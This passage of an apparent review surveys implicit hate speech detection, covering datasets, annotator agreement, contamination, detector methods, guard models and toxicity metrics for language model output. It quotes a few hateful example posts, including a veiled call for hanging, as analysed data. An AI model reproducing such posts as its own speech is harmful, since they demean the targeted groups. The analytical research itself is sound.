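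These gains are small compared with the result on ToxiGen's own test statements, where HateBERT's score rose from 0.57 to 0.96. Much of what it learned seems specific to GPT-3's sentences. The quantity of data may also matter. Training on ALICE statements alone left HateBERT at 0.60 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and training on an equal number of ordinary statements brought it to 0.61. Combining the two sets, which doubled the number of statements, brought it to 0.67.

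### Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and HateCheck

Social Bias Frames (2020) contains posts from Reddit and other sites, with structured notes on whether each one is offensive, which group it targets and what it implies. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that the dataset has 150,000 annotations and 34,000 implied statements. According to ElSherief and colleagues, 31% of the posts are questions that set up a cruel joke. A detector trained on them may learn to recognise the joke format more than the prejudice.

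For DynaHate (2021), annotators wrote posts to trick a detector. The dataset's builders added the successful posts to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process with harder examples. Annotators also made small edits that turned a hateful post into a harmless one or the reverse. This forces a detector to rely on meaning, but the posts reflect what annotators could invent and what confused particular models.

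Neither dataset is limited to implicit hate. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) tests implicit hate detectors on both and counts every abusive category as hate, so its scores partly measure detection of explicit abuse.

Hartvigsen and colleagues compared datasets by the share of texts that contain no listed swear word:

| Dataset | Size | Hateful | No listed swear word |
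|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 22,584 | 39.6% | 96.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 44,671 | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| DynaHate | 41,134 | 53.9% | 83.3% |
| ToxiGen | 274,186 | 50.1% | 98.2% |

Hateful posts make up a far smaller share of real platforms than of these datasets. Even on Gab, only 9.1% of the posts in a random sample were hateful. Detectors are therefore less precise on real platforms. A detector that finds 70% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.88 when half the posts are hateful, but only 0.41 at Gab's rate.

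HateCheck (2021) is a set of short test sentences sorted into categories that each check one ability. Some sentences negate a hateful statement, some quote hate in order to condemn it, and others use profanity without attacking anyone. The results show which kinds of sentence a detector gets wrong, which a single F1 score would not. The sentences come from templates with a slot for the target group's name, and the designers wrote them to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless, so they leave out the ambiguous posts that make implicit hate difficult to detect.

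### Other languages

Most work on implicit hate speech is in English. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists datasets in Arabic, Urdu, Norwegian and 12 Indian languages, among others, but most of them don't separate implicit from explicit hate. One exception is a small set of English, French and Arabic tweets whose labels include how direct the hate is. For Chinese, *Cracking the Code* (2025) tests implicit hate detection on ToxiCN, a dataset of posts from the platforms Zhihu and Tieba.

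Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, built a Persian dataset without selecting tweets by keyword. They took 1,000 tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022 from an archive of 47 million. They chose half of each year's tweets at random. For the other half, they ran a Persian hate detector over the archive and drew 50 tweets per year from each band of its scores, from 0.0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0. Three native speakers labelled every tweet.

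Bokaei and colleagues found hate in 31% of their Persian tweets, but only 7% of the hateful ones were implicit. In the first round of labels for the Implicit Hate Corpus, 84% of the hateful tweets were implicit. The difference comes mostly from how the two teams chose their tweets. ElSherief and colleagues filtered out explicit posts, while the Persian team's detector probably gave implicit hate low scores, which left it underrepresented in half of the sample. The definitions also differ, because Bokaei and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hate, and these make up 76% of their hateful tweets. Neither 7% nor 84% is a good estimate of how common implicit hate is.

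A low share of implicit tweets also makes testing difficult. Seven per cent of the hateful tweets is about 220, and a fifth of those, roughly 43, are available for testing. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on the dataset had an F1 of 0.04 on the implicit tweets. The model clearly did badly, but 43 examples are too few to compare it with other poor detectors. In one tweet that it missed, the writer asked "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they preferred, which Persian readers would recognise as a call for hanging.

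*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan et al., 2026) adapts HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators and language models produced 655 templates for each language, and local experts supplied the groups and slurs. The protected categories differ by country, and include vulnerable workers for Thailand and people living with HIV for the Philippines and Vietnam. Native speakers reviewed 16,415 of the resulting sentences, and the researchers kept 13,579 that sounded natural and that all three reviewers labelled as intended. They also had a language model write 19,802 more colloquial sentences, but people checked only 400 of these.

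### How much annotators agree

Annotators disagree most over whether a text is implicitly hateful or harmless. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes a project on white supremacist tweets in which most disagreements were over whether a post was implicit or neutral. In ParsHate, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. Kappa was lowest, at 0.43, for cultural and historical references, because some annotators recognised an allusion that others missed.

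Some projects report Krippendorff's alpha (α), a related measure that can give partial credit for near misses.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SEAHateCheck | Whether a test sentence is hateful | κ = 0.85 |
| ParsHate | Whether a tweet is hateful | κ = 0.69 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | The category of implicit hate | κ = 0.61, later 0.55 |
| ParsHate | Whether the hate is implicit | κ = 0.51 |
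| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is toxic | κ = 0.46, α = 0.64 |
| TRuST | Whether a text is toxic | α = 0.56 |
| Social Bias Frames | Whether a post is toxic | α = 0.51 |

ToxiGen's two agreement figures describe the same ratings, so comparing one project's kappa with another's alpha is a mistake. SEAHateCheck's agreement is high because its sentences are designed to be unambiguous.

Low agreement between annotators limits how well any detector can score. Two annotators of French comments agreed 90% of the time on whether a comment was toxic, and *ToxiFrench* (2025) concludes that no detector can be much more than 90% accurate on that dataset. This limit is only rough, because when the official label is a majority vote, a detector can match it more often than individual annotators match each other.

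The label also depends on who the annotators are. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites evidence that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both have had training. Consistent with this, experts working on the Implicit Hate Corpus removed about 15% of the tweets that crowd workers had labeled implicit hate. *IYKYK* also cites research showing that datasets disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated annotators. Of the 51 crowd workers who rated ToxiGen's statements, 57% identified as White, 10% as Black and 4% as Asian. Most of ToxiGen's 13 groups must have had few or no members among the raters.

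A majority vote hides differences in how annotators read a post. If two workers see a complaint about crime and the third recognises a slander against her own community, the post is labelled harmless. Some newer projects therefore publish information about each annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several, including CREHate, which has annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Researchers can use this information to check whether a detector agrees with the people a post is about.

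### Correcting old labels

Older datasets of general hate speech also contain implicit hate, often unlabeled. According to *Cracking the Code*, ISHate reuses seven English datasets and adds labels for implicit and subtle hate. Almohaimeed and colleagues estimated how much implicit hate such datasets contain by counting harmful posts with no word from a list of 1,800 offensive terms. The share ranged from 14% in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues to 72% in one from 2016. These estimates are rough because a post counts as implicit if the only slurs in it are missing from the list.

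They then searched four of these datasets for labels that might mislead a detector. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a detector on the dataset.
2. Test it on 500 trusted examples, which two experts wrote with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. For every mistake, find the 10 or 20 most similar training posts whose label matches the wrong answer.
4. Delete these posts, have GPT-4o relabel them, or add implicit paraphrases of them.
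5. Train the detector again, and repeat if necessary.

The procedure selected 6% of the posts in the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, but 49% of those in the 2016 dataset. A selected post may be correctly labelled and only resemble a post of the opposite class. In the best case, F1 was 12.9 points higher than with training on the original data. However, GPT-4o helped write the trusted examples and supplied the new labels, so part of the gain may be due to the detector learning to match how GPT-4o classifies harmful speech. Ruling this out would require separate human labels.

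*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites research in which labels from language models could not replace human labels but tended to produce the same ranking of detectors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites studies in which language models' labels changed with cues about a speaker's party or location.

### Newer benchmarks and leaked test data

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built *SoftHateBench* to study hostility that takes the form of a reasonable argument. They reduced 265,959 posts from six older datasets to 16,426 and had a language model extract the hostile conclusion and the target group from each. Another procedure then worked backwards from the conclusion to premises that would support it. For "this group should be expelled", it might produce a widely shared belief, "groups that increase crime harm the community", and a claim that the group increases crime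 in the town. The finished text contains only the belief and the claim, leaving readers to draw the conclusion.

The benchmark's texts are generated by a search that, as in ALICE, keeps the best partial results at each step. The search ranks statements higher if they strongly support the conclusion and take little effort to follow, and language models estimate both qualities. The benchmark has 4,745 of these texts about 28 groups. Several kinds of detector did worse on them than on the original hostile posts.

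Part of that drop is due to the method, because the search accepts only text that passes a safety filter. The texts are also close to ordinary political argument. Many readers would consider a false claim about a group's crime rate prejudiced, but Su and colleagues describe the material as compliant with platform policies, so a moderation model that allows it may be applying its rules correctly.

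Another problem is that some benchmarks reuse posts from older datasets. The Implicit Hate Corpus includes posts from Social Bias Frames and the Gab Hate Corpus, and SoftHateBench draws on both the Implicit Hate Corpus and the Gab Hate Corpus. Researchers often train a detector on one dataset and test it on another to show that it works on unfamiliar material. Unless they first remove the posts that the two datasets share, the test may include posts the detector was trained on.

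Large language models may have been trained on these datasets, which are public, since their training data comes largely from the web. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a way to check. The examples in a dataset usually have no meaningful order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign about the same probability to a shuffled copy as to the published one. If it assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order, the file was probably in its training data. The test can miss contamination if the model was trained on the same tweets in a different order. No such result seems to be available for the main implicit hate datasets, so a recent model's high score on the Implicit Hate Corpus, public since 2021, could partly reflect memorization.

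## How detectors work and how well they recognise implicit hate

In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues tested several detectors on the Implicit Hate Corpus. They left out explicit hate, so each detector had to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. The scores are for the hateful class, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
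| Perspective API | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Best word-count model | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| BERT with extra training examples | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 |

HateSonar and Perspective were not trained on the corpus, while the other detectors were trained on 60% of its posts. The word-count model gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a post, and flags the post if the total is high enough. It could not rely on slurs, because the corpus contains almost none. It still scored within six points of the best detector, so detectors trained on this corpus probably learn, in large part, which ordinary words hate groups use most.

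BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and its 12 layers adjust that vector to reflect the surrounding words. A final layer turns the result into a probability that the post is hateful. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled posts. For the best version, the researchers added reworded copies of posts, made by machine-translating the originals into Russian and back.

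Later papers usually report macro-F1, which is higher because it also counts the easier harmless class. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, a version of BERT for tweets had an F1 of 69.6 on the hateful class and a macro-F1 of 77.1 on the same test. A macro-F1 of 78 in a later paper therefore does not mean an eight-point improvement on the 2021 result. The 2025 paper's best F1 on the hateful class was 74.0, less than four points above the best BERT of 2021, although the two papers used different selections of tweets.

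### Contrastive training

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model only for giving the right label, so the model can succeed by learning a hate group's favourite topics. Contrastive training also changes which texts have similar vectors. A 2022 method called ImpCon uses the implied statements that annotators wrote for each hateful post:

1. Take a post, such as "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange", and its implied statement, "black people can't survive without white people".
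2. Use the same model to convert both into vectors.
3. Adjust the model so that the two vectors become more similar to each other, and less similar to the vectors of other texts in the batch.
4. Train the model to predict the labels at the same time.

A typical formula for the third step is:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the post and its implied statement. The sum covers the post's similarity to every text in the batch, including the implied statement. The constant τ controls how much the closest wrong matches count. Suppose τ is 0.1, the similarity to the implied statement is 0.6, and the similarities to two other texts are 0.5 and 0.1. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.01. The detector needs the implied statements only during training and afterwards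 works from the post alone.

Other methods choose different pairs. SharedCon groups posts with similar meanings and pulls each group together, so it doesn't need implied statements. LAHN focuses on pushing apart texts that look alike but have different labels.

According to *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, contrastive training makes little difference when the test posts come from the training dataset. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, BERT had a macro-F1 of 77.7 with ordinary training, 78.0 with ImpCon and 78.4 with SharedCon. The differences were larger on Social Bias Frames, which none of the three models had trained on, with scores of 56.9, 60.8 and 65.2 respectively. It is less clear that the implied statements themselves cause the improvement, because SharedCon did better than ImpCon with BERT but slightly worse with HateBERT.

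### Why scores on other datasets matter more

A detector can score well on posts from its own training dataset by learning patterns specific to that dataset's accounts, keyword search and annotators, without learning to recognise insinuation. Testing it on another dataset removes most of this advantage.

The table shows macro-F1 for detectors trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The two BERT rows come from the comparison above and the rest from *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*.

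| Detector | Implicit Hate Corpus | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 | – |
| BERT with SharedCon | 78.4 | 65.2 | 59.1 | – |
| RoBERTa with LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (2 billion weights) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (7 billion weights) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

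Guessing would score about 50 on a balanced dataset. RoBERTa with LAHN scores nearly as high as NV-Embed in the first column, but it does no better than guessing on DynaHate. Scores in the first column span less than five points, while those on DynaHate span 23.

Some of the drop comes from the wider definitions in Social Bias Frames and DynaHate, which include explicit abuse, so even a perfect detector of implicit hate would be marked wrong on some of their posts. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating how many posts a detector would get right on a platform.

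### Fine-tuned embeddings from large models

Jasper and NV-Embed are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. NV-Embed is based on Mistral 7B, a general language model, and its developers had already trained it contrastively on other material. To turn NV-Embed into a hate speech detector, the researchers put a short instruction before each post, asking the model to classify it as "no hate or hate". They passed the resulting vector to a small two-layer network and trained both NV-Embed and the network on labelled posts.

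The best macro-F1 on the Implicit Hate Corpus rose by only 1.10 points, from LAHN's 80.58 to Jasper's 81.68. On ToxiGen, the improvement over LAHN was 20.35 points. When the researchers kept NV-Embed fixed and trained only the small network, the detector still scored 76.6 on ToxiGen, so most of the advantage was already present in NV-Embed before it was trained on any hate speech labels.

Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen3-8B, language models of about the same size as NV-Embed, did worse than it on every dataset after similar training, so size alone does not explain the result. The models' earlier training is a more likely explanation, since developers train embedding models to compare meanings and general language models to continue text.

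The researchers found no mention of the test datasets in the training details of the embedding models, but the web text used to train Mistral could still contain copies of them. The version of the Implicit Hate Corpus they used has 5,460 implicit posts, more than the 4,909 in the first round of labelling, so it may include some that ElSherief and colleagues imported from Social Bias Frames. This overlap could raise the scores on Social Bias Frames, but not on ToxiGen.

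The same paper tested a more elaborate design, in which BERT also received generated background and an estimate of each tweet's emotion. The best of several ways to combine the inputs raised macro-F1 from 77.1 to 77.8.

### Class prototypes

Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, adapt a detector to a new dataset without any further training. The method has four steps:

1. Pass some labelled posts from the new dataset through a detector that has already learned from another one.
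2. Average the vectors of the hateful posts, then average those of the harmless posts. These two averages are the prototypes.
3. Convert each new post into a vector and measure its cosine similarity to both prototypes. This compares the direction of the vectors and ignores their length.
4. Give the post the label of the more similar prototype.

With 500 examples per class, a BERT detector trained on Social Bias Frames improved from 54.1 to 60.7 macro-F1 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Another, trained on HateXplain, which contains mostly explicit abuse, improved from 43.4 to 71.4 on Social Bias Frames. Fifty examples per class worked nearly as well.

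These gains are not fully comparable with those in the table above, because the prototypes use labelled posts from the dataset the detector is tested on, and the detector without prototypes used none. A large part of the improvement may come from moving the boundary between the classes, which matters when the share of hateful posts differs as much as it does here, from 35% in one dataset to 68% in another.

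Proskurina and colleagues found that incitement was the hardest to recognise of several categories of implicit hate, as it had been in 2021. Detectors trained on the other datasets recognised only 40% to 58% of it, even with prototypes from the Implicit Hate Corpus. They missed posts such as "White Alabama is counting on you", which sounds like encouragement.

### Prompting a large model

A large language model can classify a post without training on labelled examples. The prompt contains the post and the possible labels, and the model outputs one of them. Brook and Markov tested this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Implicit Hate Corpus, including its explicit posts. Gemini scored a macro-F1 of 70, slightly below a small classifier trained on the posts alone, which scored 72. When the task was to name the category of implicit hate, Gemini scored 26 and the small classifier 51. The categories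 have particular definitions, and only the small classifier was trained on examples of how annotators applied them.

The small classifier did better when Gemini supplied background for it, but the way of adding the background mattered:

| What the small classifier received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Post only | 72 |
| Post and background, converted into one vector | 73 |
| Post and background, converted into two vectors | 75 |
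| Post rewritten by Gemini to include the background | 71 |

The background was more than four times as long as the average post, so it can outweigh the post when a single vector represents both. Using separate vectors reduces this problem.

Another approach, HARE, trains a detector on step-by-step explanations written by a large model. After training on Social Bias Frames, its best version classified 70% of DynaHate correctly. A small network trained on top of a frozen NV-Embed model reached 69% without explanations.

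### Routing easy and hard posts differently

Large models are slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues use them only for posts that seem to need them. The first stage of their system inserts the post into a sentence with one word missing, along with definitions of their three types: shallow, targeted and context-dependent. BERT predicts the missing word, and the system uses lists of related words to match that word to a type. This stage was trained on only five examples of each type, but it chose the same type as human annotators for 81% to 94% of posts.

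A BERT classifier handles the shallow posts in about 0.04 seconds. Only the other two types go to a large model, which generates the explanations and guessed situations described earlier. On Social Bias Frames, the system took 1.84 seconds per post on average, compared with 6.40 seconds for a competing system that has language models debate each difficult post. Both were far slower than an ordinary detector, which took 0.05 seconds.

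For shallow posts, routing saves time but does not improve accuracy. Sending them to the large model too would have raised accuracy on three of the four datasets, including from 82% to 89% on Social Bias Frames. The system still depends on good routing, since replacing the router with a weaker one cut overall accuracy on that dataset from 82% to 52%.

The system's lead over other detectors depends on the small amount of training data they all had. Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary detectors at most 800 labelled posts, and the best of these reached 75% accuracy on Social Bias Frames. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* reports 87% accuracy for E5, an embedding model with 560 million weights, after training on most of that dataset. The two studies used different test posts, but a developer with thousands of labelled examples may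 not need routing. The system's reported accuracy also combines implicit and explicit hate, since the shallow type includes openly offensive comments.

### Newer models, and whether they flag too much

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These models are meant for labelling text in bulk and are not the strongest available. Each had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, of between 95% and 97%. HateCheck is therefore close to solved, but it leaves out ambiguous posts and the scores combine all its categories, so they are little guide to how well the models recognise implicit hate.

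Wang and Song also tested whether the models' error rates differ between groups. They filled in each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, then compared a model's error rate for one group with its average for the other six. If a model misses 10% of hateful sentences about women and an average of 2% of the same sentences about the other groups, its excess error for women is eight percentage points.

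The models showed no general tendency to flag harmless sentences about particular groups. Differences between groups mostly disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical, and the remaining false positives came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The clearer bias was a tendency to miss hate against women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanations often described a sentence about women as personal dislike, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

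GPT-5-mini flagged more harmless text in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, which compared its labels with human labels on about 7,800 texts that language models had written about identity groups. It labelled 748 of the harmless texts as hate, roughly 18%, and missed about 8% of the hateful ones. Its F1 was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians. Those differences do not prove bias, because the texts varied from group to group. Some texts were also nearly incoherent, and GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels most often on texts by OPT, an old and weak model.

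These tests suggest that newer models are much less likely than older detectors to flag a sentence merely because it names a group, but that they still flag too much messier text. A trained detector can retain more of this bias even when based on a large model. After training on the Implicit Hate Corpus, NV-Embed tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. It gave "Jews are stupid" a 69% probability of being hateful, compared with 53% for "White people are stupid".

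*When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for such differences in implicit hate scores. The system inserts several group names into the same sentence and measures how much a language model's scores vary. If they vary widely, a second prompt tells the model to judge the message without regard to the group and to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other. Because the prompt demands nearly equal scores, getting them does not show that the model judges the message correctly. The model could follow the instruction by giving every version the same wrong score.

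### When hateful posts are rare

As the comparison with Gab showed, the same detector is less precise when fewer posts are hateful. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × hateful share) ÷ (recall × hateful share + false positive rate × harmless share)

The table shows the results for a hypothetical detector that scans 10,000 posts, finding 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones.

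| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.29% | 26 | 997 | 2.6% |

The detector is the same in every row, but when only 1% of posts are hateful, 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. To reach 90% precision at that rate, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to 0.1%, flagging only about 10 of the 9,900 harmless posts.

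The last row uses a measured rate from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which took representative samples of the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, and had trained native speakers label 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No detector combined high precision with high recall in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found most of the hate, but only with very low precision. Many of the false positives were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it. The results do not separate implicit hate from explicit hate.

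The best detectors of implicit hate would have the same problem. Jasper detected 74% of the implicit posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. At those rates, only about 7% of the posts it flagged would be hateful on a platform where 1% of all posts are. The real figure might be higher, because ordinary tweets would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the corpus's harmless tweets, which all contain a word that hate groups favour.

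Detectors' precision is too low for platforms to delete every flagged post automatically, but moderators can still use the scores to choose which posts to check. Tonneau and colleagues found that the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all hateful tweets. Moderators who checked those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they chose tweets at random.

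### Distilled and other small detectors

Small detectors cost less to run on millions of posts, and some can run on a phone. Jasper's developers trained it partly by distillation, in which it learned to imitate NV-Embed and another embedding model, Stella. Jasper did slightly better than the much larger NV-Embed on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where the hateful class is entirely implicit, but almost nine points worse on DynaHate. Testing on the Implicit Hate Corpus alone would have suggested that shrinking the model did no harm. The comparison cannot show whether the loss on DynaHate comes from the smaller size or from distillation, and Jasper learned general embeddings from its teachers, not hate speech detection.

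Smaller models can also be useful. In *Implicit Hate Target Span Detection in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025) tested models, mostly under a billion weights, on marking the relevant words within posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus and Social Bias Frames. Because the task is different, the scores are not comparable with those above. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million weights, had an F1 of 72.5, and ModernBERT, about a third of its size, had 72.2. Both did better than a version of Llama with about a billion weights. The errors often involved neutral references to identity or politics. Boudraa and colleagues treat both datasets as implicit hate and report no separate score for explicit hate.

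Another way to save computation is early exit, in which a detector stops before its last layer if the answer already seems clear. Proskurina and colleagues build a pair of prototypes for every layer. After each layer, the detector compares the post with both prototypes and stops if the post is more similar to one than to the other by a chosen margin.

The researchers tested implicit and explicit datasets separately. With OPT, a small 12-layer language model, the detector used 8.5 layers on average on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and macro-F1 fell from 75.8 to 74.2. On the explicit HateXplain dataset, it used 9.5 layers on average, and macro-F1 fell from 78.6 to 77.6. Posts from Social Bias Frames tended to exit later than those from HateXplain when the overall saving was the same, so the researchers conclude that implicit hate needs more layers. The detector used fewer layers on the Implicit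 Hate Corpus than on HateXplain, but this does not refute their conclusion, because they chose a different margin for each dataset.

### Guard models and quantized detectors

Guard models are language models that check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies for many kinds of unsafe content, including hate. Proskurina and colleagues tested two of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B and BLOOMZ-Guardrail-3B, and counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a prediction of hate. The table shows macro-F1 with and without prototypes.

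| Dataset | Main type of hate | Llama Guard | With prototypes | BLOOMZ | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit | 52.7 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| Social Bias Frames | Implicit | 52.1 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 54.5 |
| HateXplain | Explicit | 64.0 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| OLID | Explicit | 46.4 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 |

BLOOMZ did worse on both implicit datasets than on either explicit one. It was 65.6% accurate on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where a detector that never flagged anything would be about 65% accurate. Llama Guard was only 52.8% accurate there. It misclassified 47% of the tweets, but only about 35% are hateful, so at least a quarter of its errors must have been harmless tweets that it flagged. Its lowest score was on OLID, a dataset of insults and other offensive posts, many of which may fall outside what a safety model is designed to flag.

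Llama Guard 3-1B also has a 4-bit quantized build, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Proskurina and colleagues tested only the original model, so their scores do not measure how well the 4-bit build recognises implicit hate. A general safety score would not measure this either, because a detector could stay accurate on threats and slurs while becoming less accurate on insinuation.

Compression may reverse decisions about implicit hate more easily than decisions about explicit hate. In the early-exit experiments, a post's similarities to the two prototypes often differed by less than 0.1. Rounding the weights changes every vector slightly, which can reverse a difference that small. To find out how many decisions it reverses, researchers would have to run the original and compressed models on the same posts, with the same threshold, and count the changes for implicit and explicit hate separately.

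## How harm in a model's own output is measured

Researchers measure harm in a language model's output in three ways. They score text that the model generates, compare the probabilities it assigns to harmful and harmless sentences, or have it choose between fixed answers. The first method measures toxic generation. The other two measure representational harm, the stereotyped or demeaning treatment of a group.

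### Prompt and score

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, a quarter from each of four bands of Perspective's toxicity score. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A language model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored every continuation.

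There are several ways to summarise these scores. Suppose a model continues two prompts four times each. The scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 for the first prompt, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | Average of each prompt's highest score | (0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.55 |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |
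| Toxicity rate | Share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more | 1 of 8 = 0.125 |
| Average toxicity | Average of all scores | 1.9 ÷ 8 = 0.24 |

Gehman and colleagues reported the first two measures. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of the same kind, adds average toxicity. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the toxicity rate.

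The same model can appear much more toxic when a measure counts more continuations per prompt. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation for each non-toxic prompt with the smallest version of GPT-2, and 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 per non-toxic prompt with the same model and found a 48% probability that at least one was toxic. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, at least one continuation would be toxic for 35% of prompts after 10 attempts and for 66% after 25. The measured 48% is probably lower because some prompts lead to toxic continuations much more often than others.

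Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of continuations, so results based on 25 continuations are not comparable with those of *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which uses 10. Gehman and colleagues compared methods for reducing toxicity using 25 continuations for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which was too slow to generate more. PPLM had the lowest scores, partly because it had fewer chances to produce a highly toxic continuation.

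With chat models, the result also depends on how researchers count refusals. If a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and gives toxic answers to 8 others, its toxicity rate is 8% with refusals included and 20% with them excluded. Marcuzzi and colleagues remove refusals and empty answers before they calculate their metrics. A compressed model may refuse more or less often than the original, so a comparison of the two should report refusals separately.

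### Scorers that miss implicit hate

A prompt-and-score test can count only the toxicity that its scorer recognises. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge. Perspective does catch some implicit hate, as its results on the Implicit Hate Corpus showed.

A weak scorer can make a harmful model appear harmless. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of explicit hate, 5% of implicit hate and 1% of harmless text. The model writes 1,000 continuations, and its developers then train it to stop producing explicit hate.

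| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 10 | 0 |
| Implicit hate | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless text | 890 | 900 |
| Reported toxicity rate | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Actual share of hateful text | 11% | 10% |

The reported rate falls by about two-fifths, although the model produces as much implicit hate as before. Readers also can't tell from the low rate that a tenth of the output is hateful.

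In their replication, Surana and colleagues steered GPT-2 with DExperts, a method that changes the model's word choices as it writes. They scored the output only with Perspective. All of the model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts scored below 0.5, as did 98.5% of its continuations of ToxiGen prompts. The researchers conclude that DExperts protects slightly less well against implicit hate. However, they acknowledge that Perspective may miss implicit hate, so the true share of harmless ToxiGen continuations could be well below 98.5%. They also did not test GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts without DExperts, so the result does not show how much the method helped.

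The method and the scorer were not independent either. DExperts uses two models trained on a Jigsaw dataset, one on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones, so it steers GPT-2 away from roughly what Jigsaw's own scorer, Perspective, flags. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field. Developers have used Perspective to filter training data and then to grade the resulting models, so neither step reveals what Perspective gets wrong.

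Scorers may also be less accurate on text that models write. RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's scores with the judgments of three of its own researchers on 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 outputs. Compression could worsen this problem if it makes a model's output less coherent, since classifiers often score incoherent text as harmless.

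### Scorers that change

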